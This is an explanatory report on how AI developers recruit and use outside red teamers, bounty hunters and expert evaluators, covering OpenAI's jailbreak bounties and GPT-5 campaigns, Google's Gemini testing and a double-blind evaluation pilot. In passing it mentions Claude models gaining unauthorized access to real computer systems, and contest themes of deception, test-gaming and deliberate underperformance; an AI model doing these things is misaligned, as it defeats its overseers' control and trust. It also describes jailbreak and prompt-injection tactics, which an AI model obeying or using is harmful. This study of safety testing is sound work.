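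On 9 July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the GPT-5.5 bounty into a permanent private program, the OpenAI Bio Bounty Program, to cover GPT-5.6 and later frontier models. It doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000. Applications stay open, and GPT-5.5 applicants do not need to reapply. The form asks for a name, an affiliation and relevant experience, and those accepted sign a nondisclosure agreement. The program is closer to a standing pool of testers than anything else OpenAI has publicly described since it closed applications to the network.

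It isn't clear whether the pool has tested GPT-6. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, but at the end of October the program's page still named only GPT-5.6 as the model to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) credits "internal and external jailbreak testing" with helping to show that the model was more robust. OpenAI's earlier account of preparing Astra for release doesn't name a bounty. The company could still have added GPT-6 without updating the page, because it had said it would tell its researchers about changes in scope.

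OpenAI has published much less about these bounties than Anthropic has about its own. When OpenAI raised the reward in July, it did not mention whether anyone had won the earlier rewards. The nondisclosure terms for GPT-5.5 covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, so a winner could not freely announce the win. OpenAI has good reasons to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret, but it could publish the number of testers and successes without revealing how anyone succeeded.

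OpenAI also has a public Safety Bug Bounty, launched in March 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). It mainly covers harmful actions by AI agents, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around the company's controls on accounts and automated use. An attacker can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in a web page it reads, for instance. A hijacking attack has to work at least half the time to qualify.

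Jailbreaks are outside its scope. OpenAI refers people who want to work on them to its private campaigns, which it said it ran periodically for particular kinds of harm. OpenAI may still pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and it can take specific steps to fix them.

### An open challenge for comparison

In August 2025, between its first two biology bounties, OpenAI ran a contest that, unlike the bounties, was open to the public. Entrants looked for flaws in gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, two open-weight models that OpenAI had just released and that anyone can download and run. The contest was held on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions, and had a prize pool of $500,000.

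OpenAI had little reason to restrict entry, because everyone already had the models. Weedon (2025), in *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI 'Safety'*, points out that OpenAI could not withdraw the models or enforce safeguards on them if they turned out to be harmful.

The Kaggle task was also much broader than a biology bounty, in which OpenAI chooses the people and sets the question. OpenAI wanted flaws that nobody had reported before, and argued that subtle problems were best found by "thousands of independent minds". It suggested areas such as deception, cheating on a task's scoring, and deliberately underperforming in tests, but let entrants choose what to look for. A panel of judges decided afterwards which findings mattered.

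Anyone could enter the contest, but OpenAI still decided what counted as a result. Weedon's main criticism concerns that decision. She welcomed the contest but asked who decides which risks count, and whether the findings would lead to changes or only to documentation. She also objected to the emphasis on novelty, which gave entrants no reason to work on known harms such as child sexual abuse material and misinformation. She wrote that it was unclear which known problems OpenAI had dealt with.

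### What a bounty selects for

A bounty selects people who are good at one kind of attack, or at least willing to spend a lot of time on it. OpenAI's network was meant to select for a wider range of knowledge and backgrounds. The hypothetical virologist in Brazil who has never used a language model would have been a promising candidate for that network, but she would probably have done badly in Anthropic's 2024 selection, which scored applicants partly on skill. The engineer in San Francisco who has spent ten years fooling AI systems would have been close to an ideal applicant for Anthropic, provided that his answers on ethics were acceptable. His shares in a rival company would also matter less than in OpenAI's network, because a jailbreak is judged by whether it gets the model to answer the questions.

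OpenAI could accept either the engineer or the biological risk expert into its biology bounties, because applicants can qualify with experience in red teaming or biological risk. But the task still rewards the engineer's skills more, because the expert's skill is knowing which answers would be dangerous, and OpenAI already decided that when it wrote the questions.

A bounty still needs expert judgement to write the questions and mark the answers. In Anthropic's 2024 round, a language model wrote the marking schemes by listing the key points in answers from a helpful-only model. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that this method had trouble telling harmless knowledge from information that would really help an attacker. A virologist could have helped make that distinction, even without being able to jailbreak the model.

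A fixed list of questions also limits what testers can discover. Someone attacking a filter for weapons information has no financial reason to report that the model gives bad medical advice in Portuguese. A broad network is better for finding that kind of problem, while a bounty is better for testing whether a particular safeguard holds up against determined people, because success is fairly easy to verify and a large reward gives testers a reason to persist.

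Reusing testers helps with the second job up to a point. They already know the platform and defences, so they waste less time when a new version arrives. But they may also reuse methods that worked before, which the developer has had the most opportunity to block. Anthropic and OpenAI both carried over earlier testers but kept taking new applicants, which should help bring in fresh approaches.

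## Do Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other developers have an equivalent expert network?

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use outside experts, but the arrangements they describe differ from OpenAI's network. Besides running its bounties, Anthropic has worked with specialists in a particular risk. Google DeepMind, which develops Google's Gemini models, relies mainly on outside organisations and seems to use the same ones repeatedly. Both companies find their testers themselves, whereas anyone with relevant expertise could apply to join OpenAI's network in 2023.

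Either company could also keep a private list of individual experts. It would have little reason to announce one unless it wanted applicants.

### Anthropic's biosecurity experts

In July 2023, two months before OpenAI opened its network, Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* described a red-teaming project on biological weapons. Over six months, Anthropic had spent more than 150 hours with "top biosecurity experts", or about six hours a week. It did not publish how many experts took part or how it found them.

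Anthropic and the experts first worked out which information would be dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and reliable a model's answers would have to be. The experts then learned to converse with the model and jailbreak it, using a secure interface without the monitoring that applies to public users. Anthropic also developed quantitative tests so that it could repeat the exercise on later models.

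The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level, though this was rare in most, but not all, of the areas studied. Larger models did better, and Anthropic expected access to tools to help them further. It judged that models probably helped a would-be attacker only slightly more than the internet did, but that this advantage was growing fast and could become a real danger within two or three years.

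Anthropic kept the details secret because they were sensitive, so outsiders can't check how strong the evidence was. The comparison with the internet looks like the weakest part. Anthropic still wanted to measure how much a model speeds up an attacker compared with a search engine, so the estimate was mostly expert judgement.

The project also led Anthropic to change how it trained its public model and to add filters. It found that fairly simple training changes reduced harmful answers, and that filters made it harder to collect the whole chain of information an attacker needs.

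Anthropic thinks a project like this takes subject experts and language-model experts at least 100 hours of working together. OpenAI told applicants to its network that even five hours a year would be useful. In five hours, a chemist may notice that a model is wrong about chemistry, but she would barely have learned how to get past its refusals. A large pool gives a developer more kinds of expertise, but for a project like this, the developer may do better with a few people who stay for months.

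At the end of its post, Anthropic advertised jobs on its red team to technical researchers and asked to hear from AI labs and evaluation organisations that wanted to do similar work, but it did not invite experts to do occasional testing. It also wanted new, impartial third parties to eventually carry out national security evaluations.

After reporting in July 2026 that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems, Anthropic said it was planning an independent review with METR, one such organisation. The review would investigate something that had already gone wrong rather than probe a model before release.

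### How Google DeepMind uses outside groups

In 2023, Google DeepMind began working with a small set of outside groups for the first Gemini model, and it described the arrangement in some detail in its 2024 technical report on Gemini 1.5.

Google chose groups from universities, civil society and business for their expertise in areas such as societal harm, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It paid those that tested Gemini 1.5 Pro and gave them access to a February 2024 checkpoint for several weeks. They could use the model through a chat window or their own programs and turn its safety filters down or off, but they could not inspect its internal workings.

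Each group designed its own tests. Some attacked the model by hand and wrote up what they noticed, while others built automated tests and reported figures. Some groups worked full time and others for one to three days a week. (In its April 2025 filing to the Hiroshima reporting framework, Google (2025) gave the lower range as one to two days, and mentioned that a government body was among the testers.)

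This gives testers more freedom than a typical OpenAI campaign, in which staff decide what they want to learn and supply the instructions. A group that designs its own test can look for a problem that hasn't occurred to the developer. But the group needs to know how to evaluate a model, and many good virologists don't. That may be why Google looks for organisations instead of individuals.

Google still had some influence over the work, because the groups regularly presented their results to its staff and got feedback on what to test next. The feedback presumably kept them from rediscovering known problems, but it also gave the company a chance to steer them away from awkward ones.

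Google's filing lists other ways for individuals to reach its models: live hacking events, research grants, challenges and a bounty for security flaws, which has run since 2010 and now covers AI products. Google also gives new products to "trusted testers" after its own staff have tried them and before the wider public gets them. These testers are the closest group in the filing to a standing pool of individuals, but they sound more like early users than specialists Google calls in to attack a model.

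### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google disclosed much less about Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it released on 25 March 2025 without a model card. At a May 2024 summit in Seoul, it had promised to explain "how, if at all, external actors" such as governments and academics were involved in assessing its models' risks.

For *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, Nolan and Kahn (2025) asked Google whether the UK or US government institute had evaluated the model. A spokesperson replied that Google had tested it internally before release and that a report would follow, but did not answer the question. Google had given earlier Gemini models to the UK institute.

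Google defended the missing card by saying the release was "experimental". Tulsee Doshi, its head of product for Gemini, said the company would publish a card when the model was ready for full launch. But TIME pointed out that Google had already offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. It is hard to see why an "experimental" label should delay safety information if the public can already use the model.

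The card appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the release. According to the timeline in PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, it did not mention outside testing. PauseAI campaigns against the development of more powerful AI, so it is not a neutral source, but other accounts also describe the card as short on safety information.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Fortune that Google might not have finished its safety tests before release, or might have adopted a policy of holding back results until a model reached all its users. Unfinished testing would be worse for the public, and the card was too brief to rule it out.

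On 28 April Google published a longer version that mentioned "third party external testers" but did not name them. In the 9 May version of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said that both its own staff and outside testers had evaluated the model for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but that it was reporting only the internal results.

That left the evidence on chemical weapons incomplete. Google's staff used multiple-choice questions and open-ended questions that experts graded, but they asked no open-ended questions about chemistry. Google noted that its outside testers did cover chemistry, but it left out their results.

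The argument resumed in August, when 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its Seoul promise. They objected to the delay and to the missing information about outside testers. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that the signatories wanted Google to name the government agencies and independent organisations that tested each new model, and to publish exactly when the testing took place.

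Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. Five months after the release, it also told TIME that its outside experts had included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. It had also shared the model with the UK AI Security Institute, but only after 25 March, so the institute's work could not have affected the decision to release the model, although it could have led to changes afterwards.

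Whether Google broke its promise depends partly on how much "explain how" requires. The Seoul commitments don't require companies to name their testers, so the lawmakers were asking for more than Google had literally agreed to. But a card that omits outside testers doesn't explain how they were involved, and the phrase "third party external testers" hardly does either. The commitments allowed companies to withhold information that would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial details. That exception might cover some of the testers' findings, but it is a poor excuse for withholding their names, which Google was later willing to give a reporter.

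Other developers also disclosed little. Nolan compared Google's first card to Meta's for Llama 4, which was about as short and drew similar criticism. TIME reported that, as of late August 2025, xAI had published no safety report for Grok 4, which it had released in July. When a developer publishes so little about its testing, outsiders have no good way to tell whether it has a network of experts, a few contractors or no external testers.

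### What changed with Gemini 3 and Gemini 4

Google published much more about outside testing when it released Gemini 3 Pro. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes working with "specialist independent groups", which Google chooses for their expertise in a field and experience evaluating models. As with Gemini 1.5, the groups used their own methods. They tested an earlier version of the model, which Google considered similar enough to the final one for the results to apply to both.

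This time Google also summarised the groups' findings. Those working on chemical and biological risks played through attack scenarios with the model. They concluded that it could save time for people with technical training, but gave others very little help and sometimes hindered them. Outside evaluators of radiological and nuclear risks rated the model's potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades.

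Google said that all these results were consistent with its own. That is reassuring if the outside groups reached their conclusions separately, and the report describes their methods as independent. But readers have only Google's summary of these tests, which doesn't name the groups. It refers to "evaluator(s)", so it isn't clear whether each verdict came from one organisation or several.

The same report describes individual experts in a different role. To estimate how much a model might help with a serious cyberattack, Google studied more than ten of the most damaging attacks of the past 15 years. One or two specialists went through each attack with Google and estimated what every stage had cost the attackers. They were advising on the threat and didn't need to use the model, so an account of "working with outside experts" can include people who did no red teaming.

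Google did name some of its outside testers elsewhere, in its launch announcement for Gemini 3 in November 2025 and in its *Progress Report* (2026). In the progress report, it wrote that it had given bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute early access to Gemini 3 and had obtained assessments from "Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode, and more". It did not say which testers made which findings in the November report.

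These are the same three organisations that Google had named for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Google seems to have something like a standing pool of organisations instead of individuals. Google chooses the members, has used at least three of them for successive models, and presumably decides which to use each time. The main difference from OpenAI's network is that there is no sign that Google accepts open applications. The hypothetical virologist in Brazil could have applied to OpenAI in 2023, but to test Gemini this way she would probably need a job at an organisation that Google had picked.

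Google's Content Adversarial Red Team, which is made up of employees, completed more than 350 exercises in 2025, according to the progress report. Google gave no comparable figure for outside groups alongside this one, so it is difficult to judge their share of the total effort.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a general section on independent external safety testing, followed by separate sections on weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation. Each is about a page long. Another section covers work with other third parties, so Google now distinguishes independent testing from other kinds of outside help.

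According to the summary on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, an April 2026 version of Google's safety framework commits the company to involving external parties "where required or appropriate". Where nothing requires outside testing, Google can decide for itself whether it is appropriate. OpenAI left itself similar freedom when it wrote that it "may solicit" outside input.

### The double-blind pilot

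In August 2026 Google announced a way to address a different weakness of outside testing, which is that the developer may learn the questions. An evaluator who tests a model over the internet normally has to send each prompt to the developer's computers. If the prompts later end up in the training data, even by accident, the next model may do well because it was trained on them. Evaluators could avoid this by running the model on their own machines, but then the developer would have to hand over the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, which are very valuable to competitors.

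*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a pilot in which neither side has to take that risk. The pilot puts the model and the questions in a secure enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer designed so that even the machine's operator can't look inside. Cryptographic checks let both parties verify that the enclave is hiding the model's weights from the evaluator and the evaluator's prompts from Google.

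PySyft, software developed by the nonprofit OpenMined, coordinated the process. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, it handled the submission and approval of each side's confidential code and data, then ran the test in an enclave on Google's cloud service.

The pilot had two evaluators. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts. Google could not see the model's responses to either set, which matters because a response often reveals the prompt.

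Anthropic and the UK institute had tried a similar procedure in 2024. OpenMined says they used GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download, and part of a public biology dataset. The 2026 pilot went further because both sides had confidential material to protect. Even so, the model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, inexpensive model already on the market. Google has yet to show that it would do the same with its most capable model before release, when the weights are most valuable and the test results could still change its plans.

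Isaac and colleagues expect double-blind testing to matter most when the tests have to stay secret. A government institute, for example, might have questions about cyberattacks or weapons that it can't show to any company. Until now, evaluators have had to rely on contracts and on developers' promises not to log their prompts.

Double-blind testing is much less useful for red teaming. OpenAI can learn from its testers' attacks only because they hand over their prompts. After a double-blind test, Google might learn that its model gave dangerous answers to, say, 12 of 200 questions, without learning which ones. That would be good evidence about how safe the model is, but it wouldn't help Google much in fixing the model.

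The pilot also leaves open who chooses the evaluators. Google worked with partners it already knew. It is a founding member of MLCommons and provided some of OpenMined's early funding. These ties may affect which organisations get to test a model, but they shouldn't affect whether the prompts stayed secret, since that depends on the enclave.

### How the developers compare

Several developers now use the same small group of outside organisations to test their models. *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, lists at least nine outside testers for one company, probably OpenAI. Two of them, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, have also tested Gemini. An organisation that works for several developers can compare their models and gets better with practice. But if it has a blind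 spot, several companies will release models with the same gap in testing. That is less likely when each company recruits its own varied pool of individuals.

Microsoft's AI Red Team is on the same list, which shows that a company's internal red team can also serve as an external tester for another developer. If the company being tested is OpenAI, the team works for one of its largest shareholders, so "external" here means little more than that a different company employs the testers.

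The table compares the main arrangements at the three developers.

| Developer and arrangement | How testers get in | Individuals or organisations | Published criteria | Published numbers | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Red Teaming Network | Open application until 1 December 2023 | Both, though the call was mainly for individuals | Seven, including knowledge of a relevant field and no conflicts of interest | 26 domains, but no figures for applicants or acceptances | Web page still up in November 2026, with applications closed |
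| Anthropic: contracted experts and reviewers | Anthropic finds them | Individuals for the biology project, and METR for a review of incidents | "Decades of experience" for the biology experts | More than 150 hours over six months | Biology project, July 2023; plan for the METR review, summer 2026 |
| Anthropic: bounties for jailbreaks | Application or invitation | Individuals | Experience in AI security or jailbreaking, though newcomers got in too | 800 applicants and 405 invitations in 2024 | Results for Claude Sonnet 4.5's safeguards, 2026 |
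| Google DeepMind: external safety testing | Google chooses them | Organisations | Expertise in the field and experience of evaluating models | No total, but Google named three evaluators and the UK institute for Gemini 3 | Gemini 4 Argon report, October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind: double-blind pilot | Partnership with Google | Organisations | None in the announcement | Two evaluators and one model | August 2026 |

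## How are testers matched to a particular model launch?

OpenAI first identifies what it doesn't know about a new model, then looks for people who could find out. In the campaign procedure that Ahmad and colleagues describe, a poor choice at any step can prevent testers from finding a problem, even before testing begins.

### From open questions to a cohort

Staff take their first questions from early test results, known problems with earlier models, and the ways they expect people to use the new one. They then develop threat models, which describe how harm could occur. Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking about each area, "risks of what, to whom, posed by whom or what?"

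The choice of testers depends largely on the harm the developer is worried about and whether it would come from a malicious user. If OpenAI worries that a model could help a malicious user with no chemistry training make a poison, it needs a chemist who can recognise a workable recipe. If the worry is that the model will confidently give a patient the wrong dose, without anyone intending harm, OpenAI needs a doctor who knows what patients ask.

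Ahmad and colleagues list 16 areas of testing, with sample questions for each. The legal questions include whether the model invents citations, and the persuasion questions include whether it forms emotional attachments with users more readily than before. An area may not need human testers if a reliable automated test already covers it. Human testers are most useful in areas where nobody is yet sure what a good test would measure.

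The testers a launch needs depend heavily on what the model does. GPT-4 writes text and code, so OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity, and whether the model could act on its own and seek power. For DALL-E 3, which makes pictures, OpenAI was more concerned about misleading images and biased depictions of people. A chemist who was valuable for GPT-4 would have had little to do on DALL-E 3, where someone with years of experience debunking faked photographs would have been ideal.

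Employees make the first decisions in this procedure because they know the model best, so they tend to recruit people for the risks they have already thought of. Ahmad and colleagues say that outside testers then help to sharpen or broaden the list of risks. This happened with DALL-E 3, where open-ended testing also exposed gaps in how the system handled self-harm images. But it depends on giving testers enough freedom to look beyond the list.

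Besides professional background, Ahmad and colleagues mention matching testers on education, gender, age, location and languages, and the right mix depends on the model. Testers' accents mattered for GPT-4o because it can hold a spoken conversation. OpenAI later used the testers' recordings, which covered a wide range of voices, to check whether the model performed equally well for different speakers.

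When OpenAI opened the Red Teaming Network in 2023, it told applicants that it would emphasise bringing "new perspectives" into later campaigns. In practice this would mean rotating members, so someone who tested one model might not be chosen for the next, even if she had done well. One reason to rotate members is that people who have tested several models may keep looking where they found problems before.

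OpenAI attached no number to this promise, and it seldom reports in its system cards how many of a cohort's members were new. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) is a partial exception. For one campaign, OpenAI contracted 19 people with biology PhDs to look for jailbreaks in the API, the interface through which programmers use its models. About half had substantial experience red teaming earlier OpenAI models through the API. OpenAI chose the rest for their background in computational biology, so they could examine whether the API would speed up work with biological design tools.

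Mixing veterans with other testers seems a sensible compromise, since the veterans knew how to attack the model and the others knew what an attacker might want from it. But OpenAI reported results only for the whole group, and the testers shared a Slack channel and built on each other's discoveries, so it might be impossible to work out which half contributed more.

### Which version do testers get?

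Testers who get an early checkpoint can still influence the model, but further training may remove the problems they find or create new ones. Testing a near-final system shows what the public will get, but the company has little time left to act on the results.

Even testing before release is late for some dangers. METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5's reasoning model for risks such as sabotaging AI research or copying itself and operating without human control, and judged these unlikely. But it pointed out that if it had found a serious danger, the best time to act would already have passed, because some of the risks begin when a company uses a model internally or when a thief could steal it.

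Safeguards complicate the choice further because they can hide a model's capabilities. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, ran the same long tasks on two versions of GPT-5's reasoning model. The version with safeguards refused every prompt, while the helpful-only version scored 0.825 out of 1 on a task about designing plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories use to carry genes.

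Turning off content filters isn't always enough to reveal what a model can do. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), SecureBio tested the model with its biological content filters disabled, but the model still refused so often on one set of tasks that SecureBio could draw only limited conclusions. For GPT-6 Astra, SecureBio had a helpful-only checkpoint for measuring capability and two configurations with safeguards for measuring refusals.

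The table compares the main kinds of access. They can overlap, as when a tester uses an early checkpoint that also has no safeguards.

| What testers get | What they can learn | Main drawback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | What the model can do, including things nobody predicted | Later training may make the findings obsolete | Microsoft's tests of several GPT-5 checkpoints |
| Helpful-only model | How much dangerous help the model could give | It reveals nothing about the safeguards, and a leak would be serious | SecureBio's capability tests of GPT-5 |
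| Near-final model with safeguards | Whether the safeguards work | Little time remains to fix them | Expert campaigns on GPT-5.5's launch configuration |
| Finished product | What an ordinary user could get | Testers may not know which safeguard stopped them | GPT-5 tests inside ChatGPT |
| Model with safeguards, plus inside information | Where each safeguard is weak | The attack is easier than it would be for an outsider | The UK AI Security Institute's tests of GPT-5 |

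In the last case, OpenAI gave the UK institute its policy on biological content, the design of its monitoring system, and the written reasoning of the monitoring models. A real attacker would have none of this information. Testers' success in breaking the safeguards with it may therefore overstate how easily an outsider could do the same, but their failure is stronger evidence of safety than failure by testers without it.

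OpenAI said in November 2025 that it normally gives outside assessors model versions intended for the public or ready for production, and offers deeper access when an evaluation requires it. It has good reason to be careful with helpful-only models, since a thief would have no refusals to get around. But this policy also lets the company decide how closely outsiders can examine its models.

### Instructions, interface and findings

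Once OpenAI has chosen the cohort and the version, it briefs the testers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend describing the model's known strengths and weaknesses, any existing safeguards, the risks to concentrate on, and how to use the interface and record results. For an exploratory campaign, OpenAI often lets people test as they like. A more structured campaign may specify the domains, the threat models and the format for reporting findings.

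Open instructions are better for finding unexpected problems, while structured ones make results easier to compare. If 20 testers each invent their own task, OpenAI may learn of 20 new problems but have no good way to tell whether the new model is safer than the last. If all 20 attempt the same ten tasks, OpenAI can compare the two models directly on those tasks but may learn nothing else.

The interface affects what testers try. API access lets them write programs that send many prompts, but it favours people who can code. An ordinary chat window shows how the product will behave for the public and encourages exploration. OpenAI also has platforms that display several answers side by side and ask set questions about them. These platforms produce tidier data but leave testers less room to pursue their own ideas.

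For GPT-4o, OpenAI changed the interface red teamers used as the model developed. In the fourth phase of testing, they used the voice mode in OpenAI's iPhone app, where they spoke to the model in real time and could show it video. This would be a better way to find problems such as the model behaving badly when interrupted than typing prompts into a research tool.

Testers usually give each finding a category and a risk rating, and Ahmad and colleagues suggest that testers also note how they chose the rating. These notes are useful because a chemist who marks an answer "high risk" may mean that the recipe works, or only that it names a dangerous substance. OpenAI needs to know which before it turns the example into an automated test.

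### How OpenAI organised testing for GPT-5

OpenAI's work on GPT-5 shows the procedure at a large scale, with more than 400 outside testers and experts contributing over 5,000 hours. It divided the campaigns into three groups according to where people met the model:

- pre-deployment research, on an internal testing platform
- tests of the safeguards in the API
- tests of the safeguards inside ChatGPT

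OpenAI gave each campaign a particular hypothesis to test about the safety of GPT-5's reasoning model. It also wanted to know whether the safeguards would withstand determined attackers and how the model compared with earlier ones. The priorities included violent attacks, biological weapons, jailbreaks and prompt injections (instructions hidden in something the model reads, such as a web page or an email). Two outside groups spent two weeks looking for prompt injections in the connectors that link ChatGPT to other services.

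Separating the groups helps OpenAI find the source of a problem. Suppose a tester gets dangerous instructions out of the model on the internal platform, but ChatGPT blocks the same attack. The model's training has failed, and some other safeguard has made up for it. Somebody who tested only ChatGPT might conclude that nothing was wrong.

OpenAI's three biology campaigns explored related questions in different ways. In the first, testers who held PhDs or were working towards them compared GPT-5's answers with those of o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model. In the second, each tester worked with one model and tried to get the most complete answers possible to ten sets of questions about biological weapons. The third, the API campaign with the 19 biologists, tested how much an attacker could get in a short time.

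### The attack-planning campaign

To test whether GPT-5 would be more useful than o3 to someone planning a violent attack, OpenAI assembled 25 testers with backgrounds in defence, intelligence, law enforcement or security. People with this experience should be able to tell which details in a model's answer an attacker would need.

The testers typed their prompts into an interface that produced answers from both models in parallel without naming either. Their broad brief covered deadly weapons, the security of sensitive places and people, and information that would help someone plan an attack, and they used their own judgement within it. Common tactics included posing as an authority figure and claiming a legitimate safety need.

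Throughout each conversation, testers rated which model's answers were safer, and at the end they gave a detailed assessment. They also identified possible jailbreaks and judged how useful the information would be for the attack they had in mind. This let OpenAI combine open-ended exploration with a measurable comparison, which is hard in most campaign designs.

GPT-5's reasoning model was judged safer in 65.1% of the comparisons (95% CI 63.7% to 66.5%). OpenAI attributed the result to differences in how much detail the models gave and to "safe completions", a training method that teaches a model to give a general, harmless answer when a detailed one could be dangerous.

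OpenAI described the effect as large and reported a Cohen's h of 0.61. Cohen's h measures the gap between two proportions, p₁ and p₂, on a scale that stretches differences near 0% and 100%, where a small change can matter more:

h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

The first term is about 1.878 for GPT-5's win rate of 65.1%, and the second is about 1.264 for o3's win rate of 34.9%. The difference is 0.61, so OpenAI must have compared the two rates with each other. But GPT-5 won exactly the comparisons that o3 lost, so o3's rate adds no information and the calculation counts the same lead twice.

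A more natural baseline is 50%, the result to expect if the testers had no overall preference. The term for 50% is about 1.571, so using this baseline gives an h of 0.31, half the reported figure, without changing the win rate. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large, so 0.31 is between small and medium, and even the reported 0.61 is below large.

The confidence interval is probably too narrow as well. OpenAI doesn't give the number of comparisons, but under the standard formula for independent observations, an interval of this width would require about 4,450, or nearly 180 for each of the 25 testers.

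Ratings from the same person are not independent. For example, a former police officer might think any mention of a building's layout is dangerous. If o3 tends to give more detail, he would repeatedly prefer GPT-5, and his 180 ratings would mostly reflect that one opinion. Ratings within one conversation are even more closely related, because each answer depends partly on what came before. OpenAI says it normalised the ratings by conversation and user, which may have stopped the busiest testers from dominating the average, but there were still only 25 testers.

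Statisticians can allow for this with a "design effect" of 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of ratings per person and ρ is the correlation between ratings by the same person. OpenAI hasn't published the data needed to estimate ρ, but if it were only 0.05 and m were 178, the design effect would be nearly 10. The interval would then be about three times as wide, running from roughly 61% to 69%.

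The published interval would describe what similar experts in general think only if the 25 testers' individual win rates were very close together, with a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points. People from the army, intelligence and the police would probably disagree more than that.

Even the wider interval is comfortably above 50%, so these testers very likely did find GPT-5 safer than o3. But the win rate doesn't measure how safe GPT-5 was, because it would still win if both models gave dangerous answers and its answers were slightly vaguer. The detailed assessments at the end of each conversation could help determine how safe it was.

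The first biology campaign used a similar design but had a less certain result. GPT-5 won 60.0% of the comparisons, with an interval of 53.2% to 66.9%, about as wide as 200 independent comparisons would produce. OpenAI again calculated h by comparing the two win rates and reported 0.40, but h is 0.20 when GPT-5's win rate is compared with an even split.

### Probing by subject-matter experts

The biology panels that OpenAI invited for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 did subject-matter expert probing. Unlike the biologists in these campaigns, they had a helpful-only model, so they had no safeguards to get past. They compared how much the model could help experts like themselves with how much it could help novices, and noted where it helped with a particular step and where it only summarised.

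The hypothetical virologist in Brazil could do either job, but she would look for different things in each. In a red-teaming campaign, she would try to trick the model into explaining how to grow a dangerous virus, and a refusal would be a good result for OpenAI. On a panel, she would get an explanation straight away and judge whether it was correct and whether somebody without her training could follow it.

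The second judgement is difficult for experts. A virologist may fill in a missing step without noticing, and so overestimate how far the instructions would take a beginner. She could also underestimate the model if she has forgotten how much beginners need explained. The obvious check is to test actual novices. OpenAI mentions a test in which novices gained no significant help, but it tested the safeguards, so it doesn't show how much a helpful-only model would have helped them.

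One exercise may need both kinds of model. When CAISI, the US government institute, had experts probe GPT-5.5's cybersecurity skills, they used the launch version, and when it refused to answer, they switched to a version with reduced refusals. This let them see how the public model behaved and continue investigating after it refused.

### How matching has changed in 2026

OpenAI's expert campaigns for GPT-5.5 were more structured than the attack-planning campaign for GPT-5. For cybersecurity, testers worked from prompts and marking schemes that represented the misuse OpenAI most wanted to rule out. For biology, OpenAI supplied some prompts and marking schemes, and experts wrote others, which OpenAI mapped to its own classification of biological risks. The testers tried to bypass the safeguards, and OpenAI checked the jailbreaks they found against the final launch configuration.

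This method works well for testing a known boundary but is less useful for discovering that the boundary is in the wrong place. To partly address that, OpenAI asked its Cyber Frontier Risk Council, a group of outside advisers, to look for places where the safeguards would interfere with legitimate security work. Nearly 200 early-access partners also gave feedback on real uses, though OpenAI does not describe them as red teamers.

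For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had four private red-teaming organisations look for jailbreaks. They received "grey-box" access, meaning they could see some of the system's inner workings. When a safeguard blocked an attack, the testers learned which stage had blocked it, so they could target that stage in their next attempt. OpenAI asked them to submit the complete sequence of each attack so that its staff could reproduce it.

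OpenAI first assessed how much forbidden behaviour each jailbreak unlocked, then how much it damaged the model's abilities. The second step is necessary because some jailbreaks confuse a model so badly that its answers are useless. In cybersecurity, OpenAI screened methods on a small part of ExploitBench, a benchmark that measures how well a model can exploit software flaws, before using the full benchmark.

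OpenAI presents its long relationships with these organisations as an advantage. Their testers have worked on several launches, so they know OpenAI's policies and safeguards and have had time to improve their attacks. This emphasis on experience is almost the opposite of the 2023 promise of new perspectives, and a newcomer might be more likely to notice a danger that nobody has defended against.

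Individual experts still contribute to the earlier steps. OpenAI held a two-day workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders, including virologists, to improve its threat models for future systems that might help experts create new biological weapons. Participants helped define the main obstacles to creating such weapons and choose evaluations that could show when a model overcomes them. OpenAI also surveyed 14 outside experts when setting provisional danger thresholds for three new biology tests. Neither exercise was red teaming, but both influenced what OpenAI looked for.

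### How long do testers have?

The time available for testing varies greatly between launches and between groups of testers. OpenAI released GPT-4 about seven months after it began bringing in experts. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes testing from early March to late June 2024. OpenAI released the model's text and image features in May, partway through testing, and held back the new voice mode until later.

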